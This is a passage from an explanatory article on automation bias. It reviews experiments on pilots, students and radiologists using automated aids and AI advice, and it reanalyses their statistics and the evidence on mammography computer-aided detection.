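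Years of flying may therefore do little to help pilots catch a computer's mistakes, which fits Kahneman and Klein's point that people can be expert in one part of a job and not another. In one study, the group even found that experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors. The effect of experience is hard to isolate, though, because pilots with the longest careers are also older and may have learned to fly in aircraft with far less automation.

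### Eighty students at a simplified flight task

Skitka's 1998 final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates who took part to meet a course requirement. They sat at a personal computer with a screen divided into four parts. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and pressed a button when one entered its red zone, or a reset button when several did at once. When their aircraft passed a red or blue marker on a map, they pressed the button of that colour. The 100 gauge and map events were spread over eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds each.

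Half the students had an automated aid in the remaining part of the screen that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but that the gauges and map were always right. This meets much of Hullman and colleagues' requirement for a well-defined problem, because a student who understood what the researchers had said knew to believe a gauge over the aid when the two disagreed.

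Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. This is the group's clearest evidence that an aid can cause omission errors, because tiredness or boredom would have affected both halves of the sample.

Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

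#### How the aid could help overall

Despite these errors, students with the aid gave more correct responses in total, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68 for students without it. The table uses the published averages to show where the difference came from. Skitka does not give a separate score for the unaided students on the six wrong-instruction events, so the table shows their total minus their scores on the other events.

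| Average number correct | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 for each event it handled properly and reduced them by about 0.52 for each event it got wrong. If those rates held at every level of reliability, the aid would stop increasing the total number of correct responses once it failed on about 20 in 100 events. In the experiment it failed on 12 in 100. People would probably rely less on an aid that failed more often, so the real break-even point could be higher. The calculation also treats every event as equally important, but in an aircraft one missed warning could easily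 outweigh eleven minor improvements.

This breakdown also helps explain two discrepancies between accounts of the study. The journal article *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) states that participants without automation "out-performed" those with the aid. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the aided students did better on the totals in the NASA report.

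The other discrepancy is in the discussion section of the NASA report, where Skitka gives aided students an accuracy of 65% on the six unannounced events. They missed an average of 2.44, which makes their accuracy 59%. Aviation Today's summary of the journal version matches the averages, with 41% of events missed with the aid and 3% without it. In that summary, 65% is the rate at which students followed wrong instructions (3.92 out of 6). The NASA report appears to give this commission rate in place of the accuracy rate.

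#### What the students believed about the aid

These students relied on the aid even though they underestimated how good it was. It announced 94% of events, but students who used it put the figure at 81% on average. Their estimates of how often its instructions were correct were also about 12 percentage points too low. So people can be fairly sceptical of an aid and still rely on it instead of checking for themselves.

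Students who made more commission errors tended to agree that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map (a correlation of 0.66) and to believe that it made their responses more accurate (0.59). Skitka's table also suggests that students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong made fewer commission errors (−0.44). She was puzzled by this result, which she read as showing the opposite, that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The correlation may arise because a student who catches a wrong instruction avoids the error and also has one more failure to remember when judging the aid's accuracy on the questionnaire.

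Skitka offers two explanations for commission errors. People may act before checking the other instruments, or they may check them but give more weight to the computer. Later laboratory work added a third, that people may look directly at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A reminder to check might help someone who does not look, but it would do little for someone who looks and sees what they expect.

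### Making people answer for their decisions

People often think more carefully when they expect to have to justify their decisions to someone else. Earlier research had shown that this expectation, known as social accountability, could reduce various other biases, so the group tested whether it would also reduce automation bias.

In the 1998 pilot experiment, varying how accountable the pilots were for their performance had no significant effect. The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt responsible for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues report the same pattern among students.

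This second result does not establish that feeling accountable reduces errors. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel responsible and to check the instruments. Pilots who knew they had checked thoroughly may also have been more willing to describe themselves as accountable afterwards. The result needs confirmation in a new sample, because the researchers made this comparison among pilots only after the planned one had failed. The title of another early account, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues' *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), suggests that accountability reduces the errors, but the result they describe is again about participants who perceived themselves as accountable.

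*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides better evidence of cause because the researchers decided what the students would be accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. The intervention therefore seems to have worked on students, although it had no detectable effect on pilots.

One likely reason for the difference is that the pilots already felt accountable before the experiment began. Airline pilots answer to their employer, regulators and passengers, and many probably bring that sense of responsibility into a simulator, so asking them to justify their choices adds little. Undergraduates earning course credit have almost nothing at stake until the researcher gives them a reason to care. If this is right, a researcher who tested only students would expect too much from a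 new accountability rule in an airline. But nobody has shown that existing accountability explains the difference, and a non-significant result among pilots does not rule out a modest benefit.

### A second person and a warning about the errors

A second pilot might catch what the first one misses, but people often put in less effort when they share a task, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen when working in groups of three as when working alone.

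She and her colleagues tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The task was much the same as before. In each pair, one student acted as pilot, handling the joystick and pressing all the buttons. The other acted as co-pilot, helping to watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The pairs did no better than the students working alone. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If partners had watched the screen independently and each had missed 31% of these events, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 events in six. A study of this size would very probably have detected so large an improvement, so the second student was not working as an independent check. A smaller benefit, such as half an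 event fewer missed, could easily have gone undetected.

The researchers also compared three ways of briefing participants. They told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they had to. The third group also had to verify every instruction, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants in each group saw the word "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions.

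The on-screen prompt made no difference. Participants who learned about the errors followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for those who had to verify and 3.84 for those who could verify but did not have to. Omission errors did not fall. In the published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise conclude that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

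The evidence that training people about commission errors reduces them is weaker than it looks in the NASA report. Skitka gives F = 12.80, which would be very strong evidence. But with 32 individuals or pairs in each group, the averages and standard deviations she reports give an F of only about 3.8 and a p-value of about 0.03. By those figures, the training still works better than the normal instructions. Its advantage over requiring people to verify is uncertain, with a p-value of about 0.12 even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Students who knew about commission errors still made them 43% of the time.

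Mosier's parallel study at NASA Ames gave professional crews similar training and prompts in a flight simulator. The errors persisted, and neither the training nor the prompts had a detectable effect. All the pilots worked in pairs, so the study cannot show whether two pilots make fewer errors than one. Comparing these crews with the single pilots from 1998 would not show this either, because any other difference between the two experiments could affect the result.

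Skitka ran the student experiment mainly to include the missing one-person group. But airline crews spend years learning to divide their work and challenge each other, and they follow set procedures for doing so. Two undergraduates, one holding a joystick and the other doing arithmetic, have none of that preparation. The students' result supports the view that simply adding another person is not enough, but it provides little evidence about trained crews.

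### Why the two error rates do not measure expertise

Nearly all the pilots obeyed the false fire warning, while students followed about 65% of wrong instructions. The conditions behind the two figures are too different to show that professionals are more vulnerable to automation bias than novices.

| | Pilots | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Simulated airline flight | Joystick, gauges and map on a personal computer |
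| Wrong instruction | One engine-fire warning | Six instructions to respond when the gauges or map showed otherwise |
| Basis for doubting it | Five other fire indicators | Gauges and map that the researchers had guaranteed to be accurate |
| Consequence, if real, of ignoring a correct instruction | Possible loss of the aircraft | One missed event on a screen |

Any of these differences could raise or lower the error rate even if expertise had no effect. A fire warning is a stronger prompt to act than a message about a gauge. An average over six opportunities is also more stable than the result of one dramatic event, to which everyone may react in the same way. Students met 12 failures in a little over an hour, whereas a pilot may fly for years without seeing one from a well-tested system. In later laboratory experiments, a failure changed how people used an aid more than a run of correct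 advice did. The students therefore had more chance to become wary during the experiment than a pilot usually has at work.

Ideally, a researcher would separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task by testing both groups on both tasks. Students cannot fly an airliner simulator well enough for their errors to mean much, but pilots could easily learn the students' task. Comparing pilots with students on that task would show how much the groups differ when the task is the same, and comparing the same pilots across the two tasks would show how much realism changes their behaviour. Neither comparison would show what a student would do in a real cockpit, but that information isn't needed to improve airline safety.

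Even the comparison on the simple task could mislead. Pressing buttons makes little use of pilots' knowledge of engines and weather, so the task might make them look more like students than they are at work. It would also give phantom memory little chance to occur, and students have no stored picture of an engine fire to fill in the missing signs. Researchers could therefore discover that effect only by testing people with the relevant knowledge on a task that called for it.

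The group's experiments support the narrower claim that experience does not reliably protect against commission errors. Experienced pilots followed an automated warning that the rest of the display did not support, and so did undergraduates on an unrelated task. The evidence for omission errors depends more on the students, because only they were tested on the same events both with and without an aid.

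### Later work on experience

Parasuraman and Manzey reached a similar conclusion in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. This is consistent with the student crew study, in which training reduced one kind of error but many such errors remained. They linked the bias to attention, particularly when people have to watch an automated system while doing other work. Both of the group's original tasks required this.

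The evidence conflicts on whether experience makes the errors more or less common, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for health-care safety specialists. Some of that conflict may be because "experience" can mean years in a job, skill at the task or familiarity with a particular aid, and these may affect reliance differently. For example, a pilot with 10,000 hours may be new to the software, while a student in the eighth trial has already seen it fail several times.

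*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces automation bias to three sources: the user, the technical design of the system, and the organisation that uses it. On this view, a comparison of pilots with students also compares a cockpit shaped by decades of airline practice with a program that students use for an afternoon.

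A 2007 experiment by Mosier and other colleagues, summarised in her 2009 article, tested how working conditions affect pilots. When the indicators contradicted each other, pilots took longer to reach a diagnosis and double-checked more information, as a careful professional should. When they had to decide quickly, they searched much less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Contradictory indicators made the effect of time pressure worse.

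## Radiologists and other doctors reading images with AI advice

The flight-planning experiments had eight or ten pilots in each group, too few to show how much pilots differ from one another. Radiologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from X-rays and other scans, are easier to study in large numbers. Many work remotely, so researchers can send them old cases over the internet and compare their answers with and without an AI's prediction. Some of these studies are large enough to test whether a result from some radiologists holds for others.

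### Combining the AI's prediction with one's own

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 were staff of a Vietnamese hospital group. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each of several abnormalities. It used only the image, whereas a radiologist usually also knows the patient's clinical history, including symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers therefore had radiologists read some cases with the X-ray alone, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the clinical history and some with both.

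For each abnormality, radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Asking for both separates how likely a doctor thinks a disease is from how much the doctor fears missing it. The choices suggest that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed finding. Someone with those values should recommend follow-up whenever the probability is above one in three.

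Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists from Mount Sinai judged every case. The researchers counted an abnormality as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with senior colleagues, which is closer to Klein's standard for expertise than to Kahneman's.

The researchers measured accuracy using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient with the abnormality gets a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own scored 0.88, so using both could be more accurate than using the AI alone.

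When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own answers closer to the AI's, cutting the average gap by 18%, but they became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

Radiologists did better with the AI's predictions when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had confidently ruled the abnormality out.

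Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. Write a probability p as odds, p/(1 − p). The model is

log(final odds) = w × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the abnormality than among those without it. A perfectly rational radiologist would adjust this ratio for any overlap between the AI's information and their own, then set w and d to 1. In the model that fitted best, w was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists made no such adjustment. They gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

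Someone can give an AI's prediction too little weight and still be misled by it. Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality, and that among patients to whom the AI gives a probability of 40%, 40% have it. A prediction of 40% multiplies the odds by six, since (0.4/0.6) ÷ (0.1/0.9) = 6. Now suppose a radiologist has noticed a faint shadow and put the probability at 30%. If the AI is responding only to the same shadow, its prediction adds no information and the radiologist should stay at 30%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate instead rises to 43%. This is above the one-in-three threshold, so the radiologist orders a follow-up that they would not have ordered without the AI.

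The researchers had not registered this model in advance, and they had to infer what each radiologist noticed from the probabilities the radiologist reported. The finding that uncertain AI predictions made radiologists less accurate is more secure, because it comes directly from comparing readings with and without the AI. From the same comparisons, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. They leave open whether training could teach radiologists to combine the AI's predictions properly with their own judgement.

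Some of the radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the AI's effect on them was not significantly different from its effect on the others. Without the AI, the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read these X-rays for real patients, so they don't seem to have been unusually careless. This doesn't show whether radiologists use an AI the same way in a clinic, which would need evidence from real work.

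### How much radiologists differ

In this experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI on the two main abnormalities, so the average effect of about zero is a poor guide to how the AI affected any one radiologist. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed results for 140 of the participants across 15 kinds of finding. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI's effect as the reduction in that error.

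Individual effects ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. These effects look small partly because most radiologists had small errors to begin with, between 6 and 14 points on average. For whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, the range was much wider, from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Some of this spread is luck, because each radiologist read only a limited number of cases. After adjusting for that, Yu and colleagues found that the half of radiologists who benefited more gained 0.47 points on average, while the other half lost 0.36.

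Yu and colleagues tried to predict which radiologists would benefit more from AI advice, based on whether they had more than six years' experience, specialised in chest imaging or had used AI tools before. Those predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points on average, and the rest gained 0.09. These facts were therefore no practical guide to who should use the AI. However, both averages are uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

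Radiologists' accuracy without the AI did not reliably predict how much they benefited from it either. Benefit is measured as the error without the AI minus the error with it. If bad luck raises a radiologist's error in the test without the AI, the radiologist looks both less skilled and more helped by the AI, even if the AI did nothing. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. When they used the same patients for both, each extra point of error without the AI was associated with about 0.3 points more benefit (p < 0.001). With separate patients, the relationship was no longer significant. The same bias could affect any study that measures skill and benefit on the same cases and concludes that AI helps the weakest professionals most.

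The simple model of advice-taking predicts that less accurate people gain more if everyone treats advice the same way. One possible reason the relationship is weak here is that radiologists treat advice differently. Agarwal and colleagues found that the weights w and d varied among radiologists. They also cite a later analysis in which radiologists with a better sense of their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

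### Generalising from a few readers to a profession

A hospital choosing an AI wants to know how it will affect its own doctors and patients, who were not in the study. A standard approach to this in medical imaging research is the multi-reader multi-case design, in which several doctors, known as readers, each judge the same cases with and without the AI. The analysis treats both the readers and the cases as random samples from larger populations. In *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, for example, 12 physicians read 230 chest X-rays twice, four weeks apart so that they would forget the cases. Their average AUC was 0.861 without the AI and 0.886 with it.

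The uncertainty of such an estimate has three sources. In a simplified form, the variance of the average effect is

V = a/R + b/C + e/(RC),

where R is the number of readers and C is the number of cases. The term a is the variation in the AI's effect from reader to reader, which is what Yu and colleagues were studying. The term b is the variation from case to case, and e is everything else, such as a reader who would judge the same scan differently on another day. The standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate may be off by chance, is the square root of V.

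The table uses invented values of a = 0.001, b = 0.04 and e = 0.1.

| Readers | Cases | Total readings per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.015 |
| 5 | No limit | No limit | 0.014 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.031 |

With five readers, the standard error cannot fall below 0.014 however many cases are added, because those five may happen to be unusually good or bad at using the AI. Adding readers has a similar limit, since the 200 cases may be unusual too. Twenty readers with 50 cases each produce as many readings as five readers with 200, but the estimate is less precise because, with these values, cases are a large source of variation. For a total of 1,000 readings, the best split is five readers and 200 cases.

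A researcher who left out a/R would get a standard error of 0.017 for five readers and 200 cases, and could bring it close to zero by adding cases. That standard error would be correct only for the AI's effect on those five people. Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating standard errors that allow for similarities among readings by the same radiologist and among readings of the same patient.

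The effect of AI advice can vary between readers even when the average effect is known precisely. With a = 0.001, the true effects on individual readers have a standard deviation of about 0.032. If the AI improved accuracy by 0.02 on average and the effects followed a normal distribution, about a quarter of readers would be less accurate with it.

The formula also assumes that the readers are a random sample of the target population, which they seldom are. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, for example, only 14% of the radiologists were based in the United States, and 63% had an academic affiliation. If the people who volunteer use AI differently from those who don't, the estimate can be biased even when its standard error is small.

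Regulators face the same question when they assess an AI product. Agarwal and colleagues note that the products the US Food and Drug Administration has approved usually support a doctor instead of working alone, so the accuracy of doctors using a product is more relevant than the product's accuracy alone. The agency often accepts a panel of experts as the standard of correctness, much as Agarwal and colleagues did.

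### Specialists, other doctors and students

Yu and colleagues compared radiologists with one another, while other researchers have compared them with doctors who read X-rays less often. In Gaube and colleagues' *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed eight patients, each with written advice. Sometimes an arrow on the X-ray also pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The researchers said that some of the advice came from an AI and some from a human radiologist, although it all came from the same source.

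In this study, "expert" meant a radiologist, regardless of experience. The radiologists had worked for 9.5 years on average and the other doctors for 10.8, but the radiologists still made significantly more correct diagnoses.

The arrows raised the other doctors' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.4 points (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that the other doctors benefited and that the effect on radiologists was not significant. These results don't show that the arrows helped one group more than the other. The published p-values imply a p-value of about 0.5 for the 2.3-point difference between the two effects, so it could easily be chance. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were already right in 88% of cases with unmarked advice that supposedly came from a human.

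All the advice in this experiment was correct, so the experiment can detect under-reliance but not over-reliance. Gaube and colleagues had used the same X-rays in an earlier study that included wrong advice, which they report doctors often failed to reject. Radiologists in that study also rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but this difference disappeared in the later study. The researchers attribute the change to people forgiving an AI's mistakes less readily than a person's. Their data fit this explanation, because ratings of correct AI advice were lower in the study that also contained errors (4.96 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale), while ratings of human advice hardly differed between the studies. But the two studies had different participants and were two years apart.

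The radiologists were also 0.32 points more confident on a seven-point scale when they believed that the advice came from an AI, but they were not significantly more accurate. The other doctors' confidence hardly changed, so testing only non-specialists would not have revealed this effect.

Results are less consistent in studies that divide radiologists by seniority. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 50 junior, 32 intermediate and 29 senior radiologists read 50 X-rays without an AI and then another 50 with one. Average scores rose by 20 points for juniors, 25 for intermediates and 17 for seniors. Without the AI, seniors scored only 6 points more than juniors (599 against 593), so rank was a poor measure of skill at this task. Everyone read the unaided X-rays first, so practice or an easier second set could explain some of the improvement.

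*The virtual reference radiologist* has a similar weakness. Radiologists always read without help in the first session and with an AI in the second, an average of about six days later. They included the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions in 181 of 240 readings without the AI and in 188 with it. The largest gains were among less experienced radiologists reading CT and MRI scans, but the total improvement was seven readings, far too few to learn much from dividing them by experience and type of scan.

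In *Can Less Be More?* (2025), De Vries, Franke and Schrills compared 11 physicians with 10 medical students on forearm fractures in children. One version of their aid recommended a diagnosis and treatment, while the other let users test their own ideas and gave feedback on them. They suggest that only the students over-relied on the second version when its output was wrong, but acknowledge that the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.211). If the true difference were as large as the one they observed, they would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

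### Wrong advice and ignored advice

An AI that is accurate on average can still make doctors' readings much worse when it is badly wrong. In Yu and colleagues' analysis, radiologists improved by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, but got worse by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. Errors that large were rare, affecting only 371 readings, but the radiologists clearly did not recognise all of them.

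In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, other researchers deliberately introduced small, plausible errors into the AI's output in 30% of cases without telling the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's altered answer first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%).

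The order could still matter even though those rates are similar. A radiologist who sees the AI's advice first never gives an independent answer, so some of the 65 might have made the same mistake alone. The 61 changed answers are better evidence of harm, because the radiologists had been right before seeing the advice. These changes also show that making an expert commit to an answer first does not prevent over-reliance.

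The kind of AI error also matters. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reports on a study in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI that sometimes made mistakes. They coped fairly well when the AI marked something harmless, but were more likely to miss a cancer when it marked nothing. The suggested explanation is that they then searched the image less thoroughly. These misses are omission errors, like those in the aviation studies. A test containing only false alarms would therefore make radiologists look safer with the AI than they are.

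Doctors can also ignore an AI when it is right. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested eight practising radiologists on prostate MRI scans, which even experienced radiologists often interpret differently. Biopsy results showed which patients had cancer, a firmer standard than a panel's opinion. In the first experiment, each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change the answer. The radiologists were right in 63.2% of cases alone and 66.2% after seeing the prediction. The AI was right in 69.3%, so on average they would have done better by accepting every prediction.

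At least a month later, the same radiologists learned how they and the AI had performed, then read 100 cases with the AI's prediction visible from the start. They followed the AI more often than before, but still scored 69.6% compared with its 76.0%. These scores are higher than in the first experiment because the mix of cases was different. On the 50 cases that appeared in both experiments, the radiologists' AUC with the AI was 0.711 the first time and 0.708 the second, so they did not detectably improve after learning that the AI was more accurate than they were.

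Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to under-reliance and note that studies with online workers had found the same thing. This is weaker evidence that results carry over from novices to professionals than the published statistics suggest. The 95% interval for the AI's accuracy in the first experiment is given as 64.7% to 73.8%, which is what 400 independent cases would produce. The experiment had 75 cases, for which the usual formula gives about 59% to 80%. The researchers resampled 400 readings at a time and do not describe any adjustment for several radiologists reading the same patient. Their p-values for the gap in accuracy between the AI and the assisted radiologists, 0.103 in the first experiment and 0.003 in the second, are therefore hard to trust. The correct values depend on how often the radiologists and the AI erred on the same cases.

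Differences between experts may have a practical use. When Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of the radiologists' AI-assisted answers, the vote was more accurate than the AI alone. Individual mistakes partly cancel out in a vote, although few hospitals could afford to have several radiologists read every scan.

Under-reliance and over-reliance can occur in the same group of doctors, so their average agreement with an AI is a poor measure of how well they use it. If a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they will agree in 68% of cases even if the doctor never looks at the AI's answer. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often advice changed a decision and whether the change was for the better. They applied these measures to four studies of MRI scans, heart recordings,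 X-rays and endoscopy, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions.

Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but the AI's influence varied a lot between the four fields and was greatest for X-rays. For MRI scans, clinicians tended to keep their own wrong answers when the AI could have corrected them. The participants included trainees, specialists and subspecialists, and each field had its own cases and its own AI, so the differences cannot be attributed to the type of image alone. A hospital that has measured how its radiologists use an AI for X-rays would still need to test them on MRI.

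## Cancer screening with AI in the laboratory and in the clinic

In a reader study, no patient's treatment depends on the radiologist's answer. Breast cancer screening can show what changes when treatment does depend on it, because researchers have studied radiologists using the same kind of aid both in the laboratory and in years of real screening.

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist considers the marks and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. These systems came before modern deep learning and marked many harmless spots, so their results can't be used to judge how well current AI detects cancer, but they are useful evidence on whether radiologists respond to an aid at work as they do in a test.

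### What the early tests promised

This research repeatedly measures sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist clears.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, published in 2003, describes a test of 19 radiologists on 120 cases. In 31 of the cases, the woman's cancer had been found between screening rounds, after a radiologist had read the mammogram as negative. The participants identified these difficult cancers in 32.2% of readings without computer-aided detection and 42.1% with it. Sensitivity rose for 17 of the 19 radiologists.

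Unnecessary recalls rose for all 19 readers, from 16.9% to 23.9% of readings of cancer-free cases. CAD added 58 correct recalls and 118 unnecessary ones, or about two unnecessary recalls for each correct one. Both changes had p-values below 0.01, but the calculation treated 589 readings of only 31 cancers as independent, which made the results look more certain than they were.

A later test, *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, found smaller gains on a set of 100 cases, 30 of them cancers. Sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3% for seven breast specialists and from 75.4% to 78.0% for 13 trainees. That is about one more cancer detected per specialist and slightly less than one per trainee.

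American clinics adopted CAD quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payments for it in 2002. Clinics used CAD on under 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and on 74% of those for Medicare patients by 2008, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They put CAD's cost at more than $400 million a year.

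### What happened in ordinary practice

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded US network, links mammography records to cancer registries, so researchers can see which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening. A 2007 study using its data covered 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics introduced CAD during that time. Lehman and colleagues later used the Consortium's data to study 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

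| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven clinics before CAD | 80.4% | 90.2% | 4.15 |
| The same clinics with CAD | 84.0% | 87.2% | 4.20 |
| Digital mammograms without CAD | 87.3% | 91.4% | 4.1 |
| Digital mammograms with CAD | 85.3% | 91.6% | 4.1 |

After the seven clinics adopted CAD, radiologists recalled about 31 more women per 1,000 and biopsies rose by nearly 20%, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. The increase in sensitivity was not significant (p = 0.32). Only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read with CAD, so a simple 95% interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 10. The data therefore do not rule out a gain as large as those in the laboratory. The clinics had also used CAD for only 18 months on average.

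Lehman and colleagues had far more data and still found no benefit. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with the software is an unlikely explanation. Detection changed only for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Radiologists found 1.2 cases per 1,000 with CAD and 0.9 without.

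Lehman and colleagues also compared the performance of 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). However, the patients differed, because the radiologists used CAD at some workplaces and not at others. They also read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include roughly 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result, but it fits a reader study they cite, in which radiologists made omission errors like those in the aviation experiments and were less likely to act on some visible abnormalities if CAD had left them unmarked.

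Unnecessary recalls rose by 7 percentage points in the 2003 laboratory test and by 3 points in the seven clinics, but did not rise in the later digital data. Radiologists may have learned to ignore most of the marks. However, clinics replaced film with digital images over the same years, so the two studies cannot isolate the effect of learning.

### When cancer is rare

Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic sees. For example, *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008) used 200 mammograms, of which 30 showed cancer. In ordinary screening, about one in 200 women would have cancer. Researchers include extra cancers because a realistic set with 30 cancers would need about 6,000 mammograms, too many for each participant to read.

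Enrichment changes how many alarms are true, even if the radiologist's skill stays exactly the same. If π is the prevalence, meaning the share of women who have cancer, then

share of alarms that are true = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)].

The table applies this to 10,000 women, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 90%.

| Prevalence | Women with cancer | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
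|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 5,000 | 4,200 | 500 | 89% |
| 15% (as in Molins and colleagues' set) | 1,500 | 1,260 | 850 | 60% |
| 0.5% (screening) | 50 | 42 | 995 | 4% |

The last figure is realistic. In the seven clinics before CAD, 4.1% of recalled women turned out to have cancer.

The same arithmetic makes the 2003 test look much less promising. If its changes in sensitivity and false alarms carried over exactly to 10,000 women in screening, CAD would help find about five more cancers and cause about 690 unnecessary recalls. The ratio of false alarms to extra cancers would rise from 2 to 1 in the test to about 140 to 1 in the clinic. Even this estimate overstates CAD's benefit, because it applies a gain measured on cancers that someone had already missed to all cancers, most of which radiologists find without help.

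Radiologists also have reason to behave differently in screening because cancer is rare there. If a faint shadow is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it, a woman with that shadow has a 95% chance of cancer in a test set where half the women have cancer, and about a 9% chance in screening. Sensible radiologists should therefore demand stronger evidence in the clinic, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity without changing their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists who study visual search call the "prevalence effect".

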